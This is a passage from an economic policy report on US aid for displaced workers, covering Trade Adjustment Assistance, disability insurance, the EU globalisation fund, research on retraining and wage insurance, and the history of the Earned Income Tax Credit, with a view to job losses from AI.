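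Congress last renewed TAA in 2015, in a law with its own end date. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes how the program shrank in two steps. From July 2021, new groups of service workers could not qualify, and neither could most workers whose jobs had moved to a country without a US trade agreement, such as China. From July 1, 2022, the Labor Department could not certify anyone. The House passed renewals as part of larger bills in November 2021 and February 2022, but neither renewal became law.

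Congress let TAA lapse without voting to abolish it. By then the bargain offered little to either side. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Stimson Center who had defended TAA since the 1970s, had already concluded that most early petitioners got nothing and that unions opposed trade agreements anyway. He wrote that TAA "buys the pro-trade folks nothing" politically, and he wanted to fold it into a stronger UI system, which is close to what Nixon had proposed. An AI version would be an even weaker bargain, because employers don't need a vote in Congress to start using AI, so unions would have no support to withhold.

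### What is left of it

The latest attempt to revive TAA is H.R. 7805, which Representative Linda Sánchez and 19 other House Democrats introduced in March 2026. The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would restore the pre-2021 rules and loosen them. A single worker could file a petition, and trade would no longer have to contribute "importantly" to a layoff, since any contribution would be enough. The bill would also cover layoffs caused by falling exports, which could help workers hurt by other countries' retaliation against US tariffs, and it would count temporary-agency staff and remote workers as part of the firm. A worker displaced by software would still qualify only if trade had also played a part. The bill went to the Ways and Means Committee and will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. An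 earlier bill by Senator Gary Peters would have extended TAA to jobs lost to automation, but it did not pass.

For now, the Labor Department can serve only people it certified before the deadline who had also lost their jobs by then. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025), about 1,925 Electrolux workers in Tennessee had a valid certification but were still at work on June 30, 2022, so the program can't serve them. By September 2023, only 3,110 people were still in the program.

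Petitions kept coming after the program closed. On March 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Labor held 1,147 of them, covering 192,296 workers, up from 150,058 workers three months earlier. The department is not allowed to investigate them, so the total is a poor measure of how many people lost jobs to trade. Some claims look doubtful: the list includes Red Lobster restaurants and Circle K convenience stores alongside steel, clothing and semiconductor plants. In May 2025 the department shut down its online filing system. The second Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the program.

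### How certification worked

Certification began with a petition from two or more workers at the same firm, their union, their employer or state employment officials, none of whom were required to file one. Unions filed many of the petitions and helped members claim the benefits afterwards, so workers without a union were more likely to miss out and may never have heard of the program.

A Labor Department investigator then had to establish that a significant number of workers at the firm had lost their jobs or were about to, that the firm's sales or output had fallen, and that rising imports of competing products had contributed importantly to both. Later versions of the law also allowed certification when the employer had moved the work abroad. By 2019 most certified petitions came from companies that had moved production or services overseas, according to Andrew Stettner's 2021 testimony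 to Congress, *Improving Trade Adjustment Assistance to Respond to the Pandemic Economy and Beyond*. These cases are the easiest to prove because the job still exists and someone can say where it went.

Equitable Growth describes a study by the economist Benjamin Hyman, who found that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry. He used these differences to estimate that the program raised earnings. They also mean that a worker's eligibility depended partly on which investigator handled the petition. These investigators had sales figures and customs records, but an investigator deciding whether AI caused a layoff would have no customs records to consult.

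A successful petition covered the whole group, but each worker then had to apply to a state agency for benefits. The main cash benefit, the Trade Readjustment Allowance, started when UI ran out and normally required the worker to be in approved training. It paid the same weekly amount as the last UI payment. Workers could receive the two benefits for up to 130 weeks in total, but the last 13 were only for people who needed them to finish a course. Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could instead claim wage insurance, which covered half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years.

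For the Texas worker in the earlier example, who could draw $520 a week for 26 weeks, TAA certification would have raised the maximum from $13,520 to $67,600 and also paid for training. Two people with the same job, wage and employer could therefore receive very different amounts depending on why their plants closed. Because TAA was built on top of UI, state UI rules still set the weekly amount, and a certified worker in Florida would have stayed at that state's low cap of $275 a week.

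Delays could arise at each stage. A group might not file a petition until after the plant had closed, and Stettner testified that petitions took an average of 61 days to decide. Once a petition was approved, state offices had to find and enroll the workers. Equitable Growth reports that many people waited months or even years between the layoff and their first TAA services. UI provided some income during the wait, but in a state that stops paying after 12 weeks, it could easily run out before those services began.

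Stettner wanted officials to skip the investigation when an employer had documented that it was moving jobs overseas. Federal law already requires companies to give notice of mass layoffs, so the notice could include the reason. Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, would go further and have states enroll everyone who receives such a notice in TAA-style benefits. This would be fast and require no proof of cause, but it would miss people who lose their jobs a few at a time.

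### How many workers it reached

As its main evidence that TAA failed, Equitable Growth says the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, while Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s.

The comparison makes certification look worse than it was. The best-known estimate of this size, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), is that 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs were lost between 1999 and 2011, or 165,000 to 200,000 a year if spread evenly. It includes jobs lost at suppliers and other local businesses. TAA's 130,000 also included people displaced by imports from elsewhere, so each figure includes some workers the other leaves out. Stettner cites a narrower count by the think tank Demos, which found that 1.5 million workers lost jobs to trade between 2002 and 2007 and that 1 million of them were certified. By that measure officials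 missed a third of the workers, which is a serious failure but a much smaller one than the comparison suggests.

More workers dropped out after certification. From 2004 to 2006, fewer than 50,000 a year entered training, out of about 130,000 covered. Workers could not get the extra weeks of income support without training or a waiver. Some couldn't find a good course, or decided that a year or two without wages wasn't worth it. Others found work and needed no help. In 2021, after the program had become more flexible, about half of participants received training, 11% got wage insurance, and fewer than 1% got help with job-search travel or moving.

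Stettner also points to 2020, when manufacturing lost 582,000 jobs but the number of certified workers rose by only 22,000. This gap is weak evidence about how well TAA worked, since the pandemic, not trade, caused most of those losses. But it does show that a cause test excludes workers by design, even though a machinist laid off in 2020 had the same bills to pay whether or not imports were involved.

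Supporters of separate aid reply that trade-displaced workers tend to have a harder time than others, because whole towns lose the same kind of job at once. Equitable Growth accepts some of this and would keep special aid as a supplement to stronger support for everyone. It also notes that a generous AI program would look odd if it gave a well-paid analyst more than a cleaner who lost a job for some other reason. It advises any targeted program to worry less about admitting ineligible workers, arguing that TAA's administrators put so much effort into keeping them out that many eligible workers never got in.

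### Where the money came from instead

Most of the public money that followed the China shock came from programs unrelated to trade. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured this in *The China Syndrome* (2013) by comparing 722 local labor markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some specialized in goods that China began to export, such as furniture or toys, and others did not. They used each area's mix of industries to calculate how much Chinese imports had grown per worker there. Because local conditions might affect both imports and jobs, they predicted each area's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

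Each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government payments by about $58 a year per resident. The table breaks down this increase by type of payment.

| Type of payment | Increase per resident per year |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8 |
| Federal income assistance, including food stamps | $7 |
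| Education and training aid | $4 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |

Smaller items make up the rest of the increase. The estimates for medical benefits, UI and TAA are imprecise, so their exact ranking is uncertain. But disability payments rose by more than twice as much as UI and TAA combined, and TAA, the only program created for people displaced by trade, accounted for less than half a percent of the increase.

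The same rise in imports lowered annual wage income by about $549 per working-age adult, and public payments replaced only around a tenth of that loss. The comparison is approximate because the payments are measured per resident, not per working-age adult. Most of the payments were also not meant for people between jobs. Retirement benefits probably rose because older workers claimed early, which permanently reduces their monthly payment.

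Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song used individual Social Security records in a 2014 paper to check whether the people who lost jobs were the ones who received the benefits, which a study of places can't show. People who had worked in the most exposed industries in 1991 earned less over the following years and were more likely to receive disability benefits.

### Disability insurance as long-term support

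Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays people with a sufficient work history whose severe medical condition prevents substantial work and is likely to last at least a year or end in death. Benefits depend on past earnings and can continue until retirement age, and Medicare coverage begins after two years. SSDI comes closer to replacing wages long term than any other federal program a displaced worker of 50 might turn to.

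David Autor and Mark Duggan explained in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003) how disability benefits came to support people who lose their jobs. Many people with a bad back or a heart condition keep working because their job pays more than the benefit. Autor and Duggan call them "conditional applicants" because they would apply if they lost the job. Three changes made applying more attractive after 1984. Congress relaxed the medical screening, particularly for pain and mental illness. The benefit formula adjusted past earnings for growth in average wages, so as low-paid workers' wages fell behind the average, their benefits rose relative to what a new job would pay. Demand for workers with little education also fell.

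In 2001, 5.3 million people under 65 were on SSDI, and their share of the population had grown by 60% since 1984. Autor and Duggan estimated that the changes doubled the likelihood that a displaced high-school dropout would leave the labor force and lowered the measured unemployment rate by half a percentage point. Disability recipients who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed, so an automatic trigger based on the unemployment rate would have missed them.

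SSDI is a poor substitute for income support because claimants must prove they can't work and then have good reason not to try. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) compared applicants whose cases went to stricter and more lenient examiners. They found that employment among borderline applicants would have been 28 percentage points higher two years later without the benefit. City Journal's worry that payments reduce work is better supported for SSDI than for UI. Some displaced workers left the labor force for good because the only lasting support required them to.

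SSDI is unlikely to do the same for many people displaced by AI. The number of disabled workers receiving it has fallen from nearly 9 million in 2014 to a little over 7 million, as baby boomers moved to retirement benefits, applications dropped and judges approved fewer appeals. The rules also suit office workers poorly. An examiner asks whether the applicant can still do a job they held recently and, if not, whether they could do other work. The rules on other work are more lenient for people over 50 with limited education and few transferable skills. A former furniture worker with a damaged spine might qualify that way, but a bookkeeper who can still do desk work would be turned down at the earlier question.

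Social Security can deny disability benefits to a bookkeeper who is still able to do the job, even if nobody hires bookkeepers anymore. The Supreme Court settled this in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003). Pauline Thomas had operated an elevator until her employer eliminated the job, and she then applied for disability benefits. Social Security turned her down because she could still operate an elevator. She argued that such jobs had almost vanished, and the Court ruled unanimously that the agency did not have to consider that. Healthy workers who lose their jobs to AI will not qualify. Workers with a serious physical or mental illness still will, and some of them will apply only after AI has taken their job.

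### Europe drops the question of cause

The European Union faced the same problem with its European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, created in 2006, and partly solved it. The fund helps national governments pay for services after large layoffs. At first, a government applying for money had to show that changes in world trade had caused the layoffs. From 2009 it could cite the financial crisis instead. Rules adopted in 2021 removed the need to show a particular cause, so any major restructuring now counts, including one due to automation. They also lowered the minimum number of displaced workers from 500 to 200 and renamed the fund the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers.

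The fund is much smaller than TAA was. By about 2021 it had offered help to roughly 160,000 workers in total, at a cost of some €650 million. In the mid-2000s, TAA certified more people than that in an average two-year period. In one of its larger early cases, the fund provided €14.8 million, about €6,200 each, for 2,400 people who lost their jobs when Dell moved production from Limerick to Poland. Under the new rules it supported Air France workers laid off during the pandemic, whose job losses would have been hard to attribute to globalisation.

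Europe can do without the cause test partly because the fund provides little income support. It finances training, job counseling and grants to start a business, and it limits allowances for people in training or looking for work to 35% of each package. National unemployment systems provide the main income support, and most of them are more generous than those of American states. But the European Court of Auditors found in 2013 that about a third of the fund's money that it examined had gone to income support that the countries would have paid anyway.

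The fund remained slow and small after it stopped requiring a particular cause of job loss. Workers cannot apply themselves. Their government must apply, then the European Commission must assess the case, and the Parliament and the member states must release the money. The auditors found that approval took most of a year on average, though governments can start spending before then and claim the money back. A small country with 150 layoffs at one firm normally gets nothing. The fund has often spent far below its limit, and in 2024 EU leaders cut its annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million (both in 2018 prices) to free money for other priorities.

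The Commission proposed in April 2025 to let the fund help workers who are about to lose their jobs, which would avoid one of TAA's worst delays. A few months later it proposed an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that would merge most social and regional funds into a single plan for each country. The fund's present budget runs to the end of 2027, and there may be no separate European fund for displaced workers after that.

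## Whether retraining and wage insurance raise earnings

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) certification was worth having only if the training and wage insurance that came with it raised people's earnings. The official evaluation and a later study reached opposite conclusions about training. The evidence on wage insurance is more favorable, but it comes from a very small program.

### The official evaluation

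In 2004 the Labor Department hired two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, to find out whether TAA worked. The law entitled every certified worker to benefits, so the firms couldn't run a randomized trial and used a matched comparison group instead. They picked 26 states at random and sampled workers from petitions certified between November 2005 and October 2006 (D'Amico and Schochet 2012, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*). They matched these workers with unemployment insurance (UI) claimants who could not use TAA but came from similar areas and had lost similar jobs at about the same time. Interviewers telephoned both groups about 29 months after the UI claim and again almost two years later.

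About two-thirds of TAA participants got some training, against 27% of the comparison group, so they worked less in the first two years. By the fourth year they were working nearly as much as the comparison group. Their earnings that year were either $3,300 lower or about the same, depending on how the researchers chose the comparison group. Over the four years, participants had less total income, even counting TAA's payments.

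*The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012) used these results to estimate that the program had a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. Critics have cited this figure against the program, as in the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. Participants bore about half of the cost, or $26,837, according to The Daily Signal's *Program in Trade Bill Likely Hurts, Not Helps, Workers and Promotes Cronyism*. The main reasons were that participants spent long periods out of work and earned lower hourly wages afterwards. According to the analysis, TAA's benefits could still exceed its costs if the program made trade agreements even modestly easier to pass.

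Most of these workers lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, and about half of the trainees finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun. Heritage points out that the evaluators expected the recession to have lowered earnings in both groups. But people who had skipped training were more likely to have found work before the recession, while many trainees were looking for their first new job during it.

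The four-year window is also short for courses that could last more than two years. D'Amico and Schochet calculated that participants would gain overall if they earned at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement, but nobody could tell from the data whether they would.

Selection is a harder problem because matching can only account for differences that researchers can see. About half of eligible workers never used TAA's main services. Someone who found a decent job within a month had no reason to enroll, so those who enrolled probably included more people who expected a long search. Among participants, 83% used up their unemployment insurance, compared with 45% of the comparison group, although time spent in training explains some of that gap.

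The evaluators therefore ran a second comparison, using only people who had exhausted their UI. In it, trainees were 11.3 percentage points more likely to be working in the last quarter of the four years. This may overstate TAA's benefit, because the comparison group consists of people who had failed to find lasting work quickly, while some trainees might have been able to find it but chose to study instead. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two results as a lower and an upper bound.

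The averages also include the roughly half of participants who drew income support without taking TAA-funded training, some with a waiver because they were close to retirement. These participants did worse than the comparison group throughout. Including them makes sense in an evaluation of TAA as a whole, but makes the $53,802 a poor measure of what retraining does.

### Lenient and strict investigators

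*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) avoided the selection problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. The comparison worked because the Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators more or less by chance.

Suppose that lenient investigators approve 70% of a certain kind of petition and strict ones 50%, and that workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators later earn $1,000 more on average. Only the extra 20% of workers were affected by the difference, so approval must have raised their earnings by about $5,000 each. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

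Hyman used Census Bureau records to follow about 300,000 workers covered by 20 years of petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Trainees gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

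The annual earnings gains from retraining shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman thinks the skills went out of date. Most of the courses led to vocational qualifications that took less time than a college degree, and the gains faded only in states where training was short. This is worrying because AI could make newly learned skills obsolete faster than trade did.

The two studies' findings differ for several reasons. Mathematica's team compared people who chose to enroll with people who couldn't, over four years that included a severe recession. Hyman compared people who were, by chance, more or less likely to qualify, over ten years and many different labor markets. His design handles selection bias much better, so his finding that training raised earnings deserves more weight. But it applies to workers with borderline petitions, on which investigators might disagree, and workers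 whose job losses were clearly due to trade may have responded differently.

Studies of whether TAA was worth its cost disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. Hyman estimates that two years of training cost the public about $10,000 a year, plus $15,000 a year in income support. The total is about $50,000, roughly what trainees gained. He estimates a rate of return between 0% and 9.1% a year and considers this a lower bound, partly because TAA may have kept some people off disability benefits.

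A rough calculation allows the two results to be compared. If the gains stop after ten years, participants in the official evaluation needed to gain about $4,500 a year from the fifth year to the tenth to recover their own loss, and about $9,000 a year to cover the full cost to society. Hyman's trainees went from $10,000 behind to $50,000 ahead, an average gain of about $7,500 a year over the eight years after training. Gains of that size would have left participants in the official evaluation better off, but would have fallen somewhat short of the full cost to society. Solon and Gramm's view that such programs do little for workers is therefore too harsh, but retraining through TAA was expensive for what it achieved.

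### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance starts when a displaced worker takes a new job, which is when UI normally stops. TAA's version covered half the drop in pay for up to two years. Congress created it as a pilot in 2002 and made it permanent in 2009 as Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance.

Wage insurance is meant to change how people look for work. To someone who used to earn $50,000, a $40,000 job is worth $45,000 while the payments last. Economists expect such a worker to accept lower offers and to search harder, since those offers are now worth more. The danger is that people settle for a bad job and are stuck in it when the payments end.

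Suppose the Texas worker from the earlier examples, who earned $52,000, is 52 years old, has a TAA certification and finds a new job at $36,000. The gap is $16,000, so wage insurance pays $8,000 a year. Total payments could not exceed $10,000, so they stop after 15 months. Over two years the worker earns $32,000 less than before, and wage insurance replaces $10,000 of that. The table adds three other cases under the same rules.

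| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap, per year | Total paid over two years | Share of the two-year loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 | $46,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| $52,000 | $36,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 (cap reached after 15 months) | 31% |
| $104,000 | $49,000 | $27,500 | $10,000 (cap reached after about 4 months) | 9% |
| $104,000 | $60,000 | None: new pay is above the limit | $0 | 0% |

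People whose new jobs paid more than $50,000 a year could not claim wage insurance, so the person in the last row lost $44,000 a year and got nothing. That limit would exclude many of the professionals who now worry about AI. In 2009 Congress briefly raised the earnings limit to $55,000 and the benefit cap to $12,000, then reversed both changes. The cap was $10,000 in both the 2002 pilot and the 2021 program, although prices had risen by about half, which is a clear case of policy drift.

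Wage insurance also excluded workers who were under 50, returned to their old employer, or worked part-time without taking approved training. People who found no job got nothing from it, though they could still claim TAA's income support if they trained.

The two years began when the worker found a job or used up state UI, whichever came first. Someone in Texas who needed a year to find work would have 78 weeks of wage insurance left. In Florida, where UI stops after 12 weeks, the same person would have only 64. A state that cut UI therefore also shortened a federal benefit meant for people going back to work.

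### What wage insurance did

The age rule made it possible to test wage insurance by comparing workers who lost their jobs in the same layoff, some just over 50 and others a couple of years younger. They were alike in most ways, but only the older ones could claim it. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) linked petitions filed from May 2009 to earnings records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. It tested for a jump in employment and earnings at age 50, leaving out workers who would turn 50 soon after the layoff.

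Disability insurance complicates the comparison because its rules also ease at 50, and some people then leave the labor force regardless of what TAA offers. Hyman and his coauthors measured this effect among the 48,500 workers in their sample whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, employment among certified workers was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it, while among denied workers it was 7.7 points lower. The difference, about 16 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

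Over the first two years, wage insurance raised the share of eligible workers with a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect faded to nothing after four years. By then eligible workers had earned $18,260 more in total, not counting the insurance payments, than similar workers just too young to claim, who had earned about $68,600. The gain is about a quarter of the $72,800 loss calculated earlier for a worker on $52,000.

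Much of the $18,260 estimate comes from the denied group. In NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, denied workers just over 50 had earned about $14,000 less in total after four years than denied workers just under 50. The estimate therefore depends on certified workers being likely to have the same gap without wage insurance.

Hyman and colleagues tested this assumption at age 55, when disability rules ease again but wage insurance doesn't change. Certified workers' employment fell at that age by about as much as denied workers' had at 50, which makes the assumption believable. Employment among certified workers also rose before any adjustment, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Its size is less certain, with estimates from other versions of the sample ranging from about $12,000 to $22,000.

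Most of the earnings gain from wage insurance came from people getting back to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers' first new jobs paid no less than other people's, despite fears that they would settle for worse ones. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work longer, so returning quickly made up for being less choosy. Wage insurance sped up the same kind of return to work, but it did not help people move into growing industries, which some of its supporters had hoped it would do.

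Earlier trials of wage insurance abroad had disappointing results, and few people used them. Canada offered 75% of the gap between old and new earnings, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. Germany required workers to apply before starting a new job. The American pilot also had a 26-week deadline, and take-up was low until Congress dropped the deadline in 2009. Hyman and colleagues note that more than 40% of the eligible workers who found jobs in the American study took longer than 26 weeks, so such a deadline excludes many of the people who need the payment.

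*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) compares wage insurance with training more directly, using records for 2,030 TAA workers in Virginia. Most of those aged 45 to 49 used training or its income support, while about 30% of those aged 50 to 54 took wage insurance. The older group went back to work sooner, but after three years it earned the same as the younger group or slightly less. Because older workers earn less after a layoff anyway, this comparison probably understates the effect of wage insurance. Even if the two work only equally well, wage insurance is far cheaper, at an average of about $5,600 per recipient.

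### Whether it would pay for itself at a larger scale

Hyman and colleagues conclude that the program more than paid for itself. They estimate that, per eligible worker, the government spent about $2,970 on payments and $149 on administration, and saved $10,818 because these workers drew less unemployment insurance and paid more tax.

Slightly over half of that saving was lower UI spending, which reflects TAA's unusually long benefits. A worker who can draw UI for up to 130 weeks usually saves the government three months of payments by finding a job three months sooner, while one whose UI would have run out after 26 weeks may save it nothing. The extra tax alone was a little under $5,000, which still covers the cost. But the margin would disappear if every eligible worker collected the average $5,600, or if Congress raised the caps enough to help someone who used to earn $104,000. Take-up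 was limited partly because only about half of eligible workers knew the program existed.

The calculation also assumes that wage insurance doesn't affect the rest of the labor market (a partial-equilibrium assumption). That assumption was reasonable for TAA, since fewer than 0.3% of people filing new UI claims were eligible and employers generally didn't know who received the payments. It would not be safe for a program covering most displaced workers, which Marinescu and others would like to see. Employers might offer lower wages once they knew the government would make up half the difference.

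Subsidized workers might also take jobs that other people would have got. In a trial of job-placement help for young graduates in France, published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that some of the gains for those who got help came at the expense of job seekers who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce.

Wage insurance also depends on people finding new jobs. The American study covered layoffs between 2009 and 2013, when unemployment was high, and the insurance had similar effects in counties with higher and lower unemployment. Wage insurance could therefore suit the moderate shock that Prasad fears, in which people find work again but earn less. It would pay very few people in the mass joblessness that Casar wants to prepare for.

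### Retraining workers whose jobs are exposed to AI

The federal Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) pays for training regardless of why someone lost a job. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used WIOA records to study how well people from occupations exposed to AI do after retraining, in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* An occupation is exposed if a machine or a language model could do many of its tasks. The most common exposed occupations in the study were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025).

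Hyman and colleagues studied 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024, comparing trainees with similar workers who asked for help but got only job-search assistance. Before 2020, training raised the earnings of workers exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022 to 2024, the gain was $3,000 a quarter. Most of the increase came from people moving to occupations less exposed to AI, and less of it from learning to work with AI.

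The first version of the study, with data to 2023, is less encouraging for plans to teach everyone AI skills. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who took more general training, according to the abstract quoted in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The gains also came mainly from the years with the worst labor shortages, so they might shrink in a slump caused by AI, when far more people would be retraining for the same jobs.

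The study can't rule out selection bias, because people who sign up for training may be more determined than those who choose job-search help. It also measures exposure to AI rather than job loss caused by AI, and many of these workers lost their jobs for other reasons before AI could do much of their work. Moving to a less exposed occupation helps only while it stays less exposed.

Randomized trials give stronger evidence that training can work, because a lottery among applicants removes the selection problem, though they cover a different group. Sectoral training prepares people for particular jobs in an industry that is hiring locally, such as health care or information technology, usually with employers helping to choose the skills. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues reviewed trials of several of these programs in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that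 earnings rose by roughly 10% to 40% after training, largely because participants moved into better-paid occupations. That is a better result than the official evaluation found for TAA.

But these programs mostly enrolled low-wage workers, many of them young, for whom a technician's job meant a raise. For a 52-year-old bookkeeper who had earned $70,000, the same job could be a pay cut. The programs also tested applicants' basic skills and motivation and turned many away, which a training entitlement for everyone displaced by AI could not do.

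## Whether a tax credit for workers helps people who have lost their jobs

Many displaced workers find another job that pays less than the old one. Wage insurance covered part of the difference for two years at most, and only for older workers with a Trade Adjustment Assistance certification. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the refundable federal credit for low earners, has no time limit and doesn't depend on why a job ended. In 2010 it paid nearly $59 billion to more than 26 million taxpayers, according to an IRS fact sheet (2011). But the credit pays nothing to people without earnings, and Congress adopted it after rejecting a plan that would have paid them.

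### From a guaranteed income to a work bonus

On August 8, 1969, Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed families with children $500 a year for each adult and $300 for each child (Zelleke 2019, *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan*). A family of four would have had at least $1,600, roughly $14,000 in today's prices and less than half the poverty line at the time. Families with a working parent could also have qualified.

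The plan was a form of negative income tax, in which the government pays the full amount to a family with no income and reduces it as earnings rise. Under Nixon's plan, a family kept the whole payment until it earned $720 a year, then lost 50 cents for each further dollar. For a family of four, the payment reached zero once it earned $3,920 a year. A laid-off parent could have collected it without proving what had caused the layoff, and it would not have run out after 26 weeks.

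The House passed Nixon's plan in 1970 by a margin of 88 votes, according to Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*, and passed a revised version the next year. The Senate Finance Committee rejected it twice, and the historian Molly Michelmore writes that both conservatives and liberals reviled it. Conservatives objected to paying people who didn't work. Welfare rights groups thought $1,600 was far too little, and many northern states already paid poor families more. A last attempt failed in the Senate in 1972, and Nixon dropped the plan in 1974.

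In the introduction to *The Failed Welfare Revolution*, the sociologist Brian Steensland stresses how close Nixon's guaranteed income plan came to passing and how much support the idea had in both parties during the 1960s. He argues that it failed because Americans sort poor people into those who deserve help and those who don't. The plan put both groups in one program, so working families who might have gained from it saw it as welfare.

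The committee's chairman, Senator Russell Long of Louisiana, proposed an alternative that kept the two groups apart. His "work bonus" would add to the wages of poor workers, and people who earned more would get more. *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* (Crandall-Hollick, 2022), a legislative history for the Congressional Research Service, quotes Long calling it "a dignified way" to help. He also wanted to refund some of the Social Security tax that low earners paid. The Senate passed the work bonus in 1972, 1973 and 1974, and the House refused it each time.

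The House accepted the credit in 1975, during a recession, when Congress wanted to put money into the hands of people who would spend it. Renamed the Earned Income Tax Credit, it paid parents 10% of their first $4,000 of earnings. Above that, the credit shrank as earnings rose, reaching zero at $8,000. It was due to expire after one year. The Senate's bill would have made states cut cash welfare by the amount their residents received from the credit, but negotiators dropped that clause.

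A family of four with a jobless parent and no earnings would have received $1,600 under Nixon's plan and gets nothing from the tax credit. If the family earned $2,000, Nixon's plan would have paid $960, while the 1975 credit paid $200. At $4,000, Nixon's plan would have paid nothing, while the credit paid its maximum of $400.

Congress kept renewing the credit, made it permanent in 1978 and then enlarged it repeatedly.

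| First year in effect | What Congress changed | Maximum credit that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | One-year credit for working parents | $400 |
| 1979 | Permanent credit, slightly larger | $500 |
| 1987 | Larger credit that rises with prices | $851 |
| 1991 | Slightly more for families with two or more children | $1,235 |
| 1994 | Much more for parents; first credit for workers without children | $2,528 with two or more children, $306 with none |
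| 2009 | Higher rate for families with three or more children | $5,657 |
| 2021 | Larger credit for workers without children, for one year | $1,502 with no children |

The 1986 increase in the credit, which took effect in 1987, mostly made up for inflation. Prices had doubled since 1975, while the maximum credit had risen only to $550. The same law tied the credit to inflation, so it could not lose value on that scale again. The 1993 law made the largest expansion. By 1996, when it had fully taken effect, parents of two received 40% of their earnings up to a maximum of $3,556.

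For 2021, the pandemic relief law doubled the credit rate for workers without children to 15.3% of their first $9,820 of earnings. This gives the $1,502 maximum in the table, up from $538 in 2020. (Crandall-Hollick's summary prints the 2021 maximum as $1,052, with two digits switched.) The law also opened the credit to most workers aged 19 to 24 and to people over 64. These changes lapsed at the end of the year, and the big tax law of 2025 did not change the credit, according to ustax.tools' *Earned Income Credit for 2027*. The amounts for 2026 and 2027 differ only because of inflation.

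### Why the credit grew while cash welfare shrank

The annual cost of the EITC rose from $2 billion in 1980 to $12 billion in 1992, and the 1993 budget law added about $20 billion over five years while cutting billions from Medicare and federal pensions (The American Prospect's *Happy Returns*, 1994). By 2002 the credit cost about $32 billion a year, more than the $30 billion that states and the federal government together spent on welfare in 2001, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Antipoverty design*.

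Cash welfare, by contrast, has shrunk. In 1996 Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the program Nixon had wanted to abolish, with grants to states, time limits and work requirements. It fixed the main grant at about $16.5 billion a year and has never raised it for inflation. The number of families receiving cash welfare fell from about 5 million in 1994 to about 1 million by the early 2020s.

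The earned income tax credit (EITC) grew partly because its supporters could attach it to tax bills that Congress badly wanted to pass. The Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee write tax law, and they produce a large bill of this kind every few years. Supporters put the credit in a stimulus bill in 1975, then expanded it through tax reform in 1986, deficit deals in 1990 and 1993, and another stimulus in 2009. The 1993 deal added a credit for workers without children to offset a rise in the gasoline tax. In 2015 the White House and Senate Democrats made the 2009 increases permanent as part of a bargain over business tax breaks. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) grew the same way through trade bills, but Congress passes tax bills far more often. Unlike TAA, the EITC doesn't expire if the next bargain fails.

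The link to work also gave both parties a reason to like the credit. In 1989 the Wall Street Journal reported that it appealed to politicians as far apart as Vice President Dan Quayle and Tom Downey, a liberal Democrat from New York. Columbia Political Review's *Is This the New Welfare State?* quotes the historian Dennis Ventry calling the credit "both an anti-poverty and an anti-welfare program". Economists helped design it, but Ventry (2000) argues in *The Collision of Tax and Welfare Politics* that politics mattered more to its growth.

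Finally, the credit looks like tax relief. Equitable Growth's *The Earned Income Tax Credit* notes that the IRS can run it without caseworkers, that recipients face less stigma than people on welfare, and that tax credits may escape the caps Congress sets on spending. Budget tables do count the refunded part as spending, but no committee has to find money for it each year. (Political scientists have studied how such hidden spending affects public support.)

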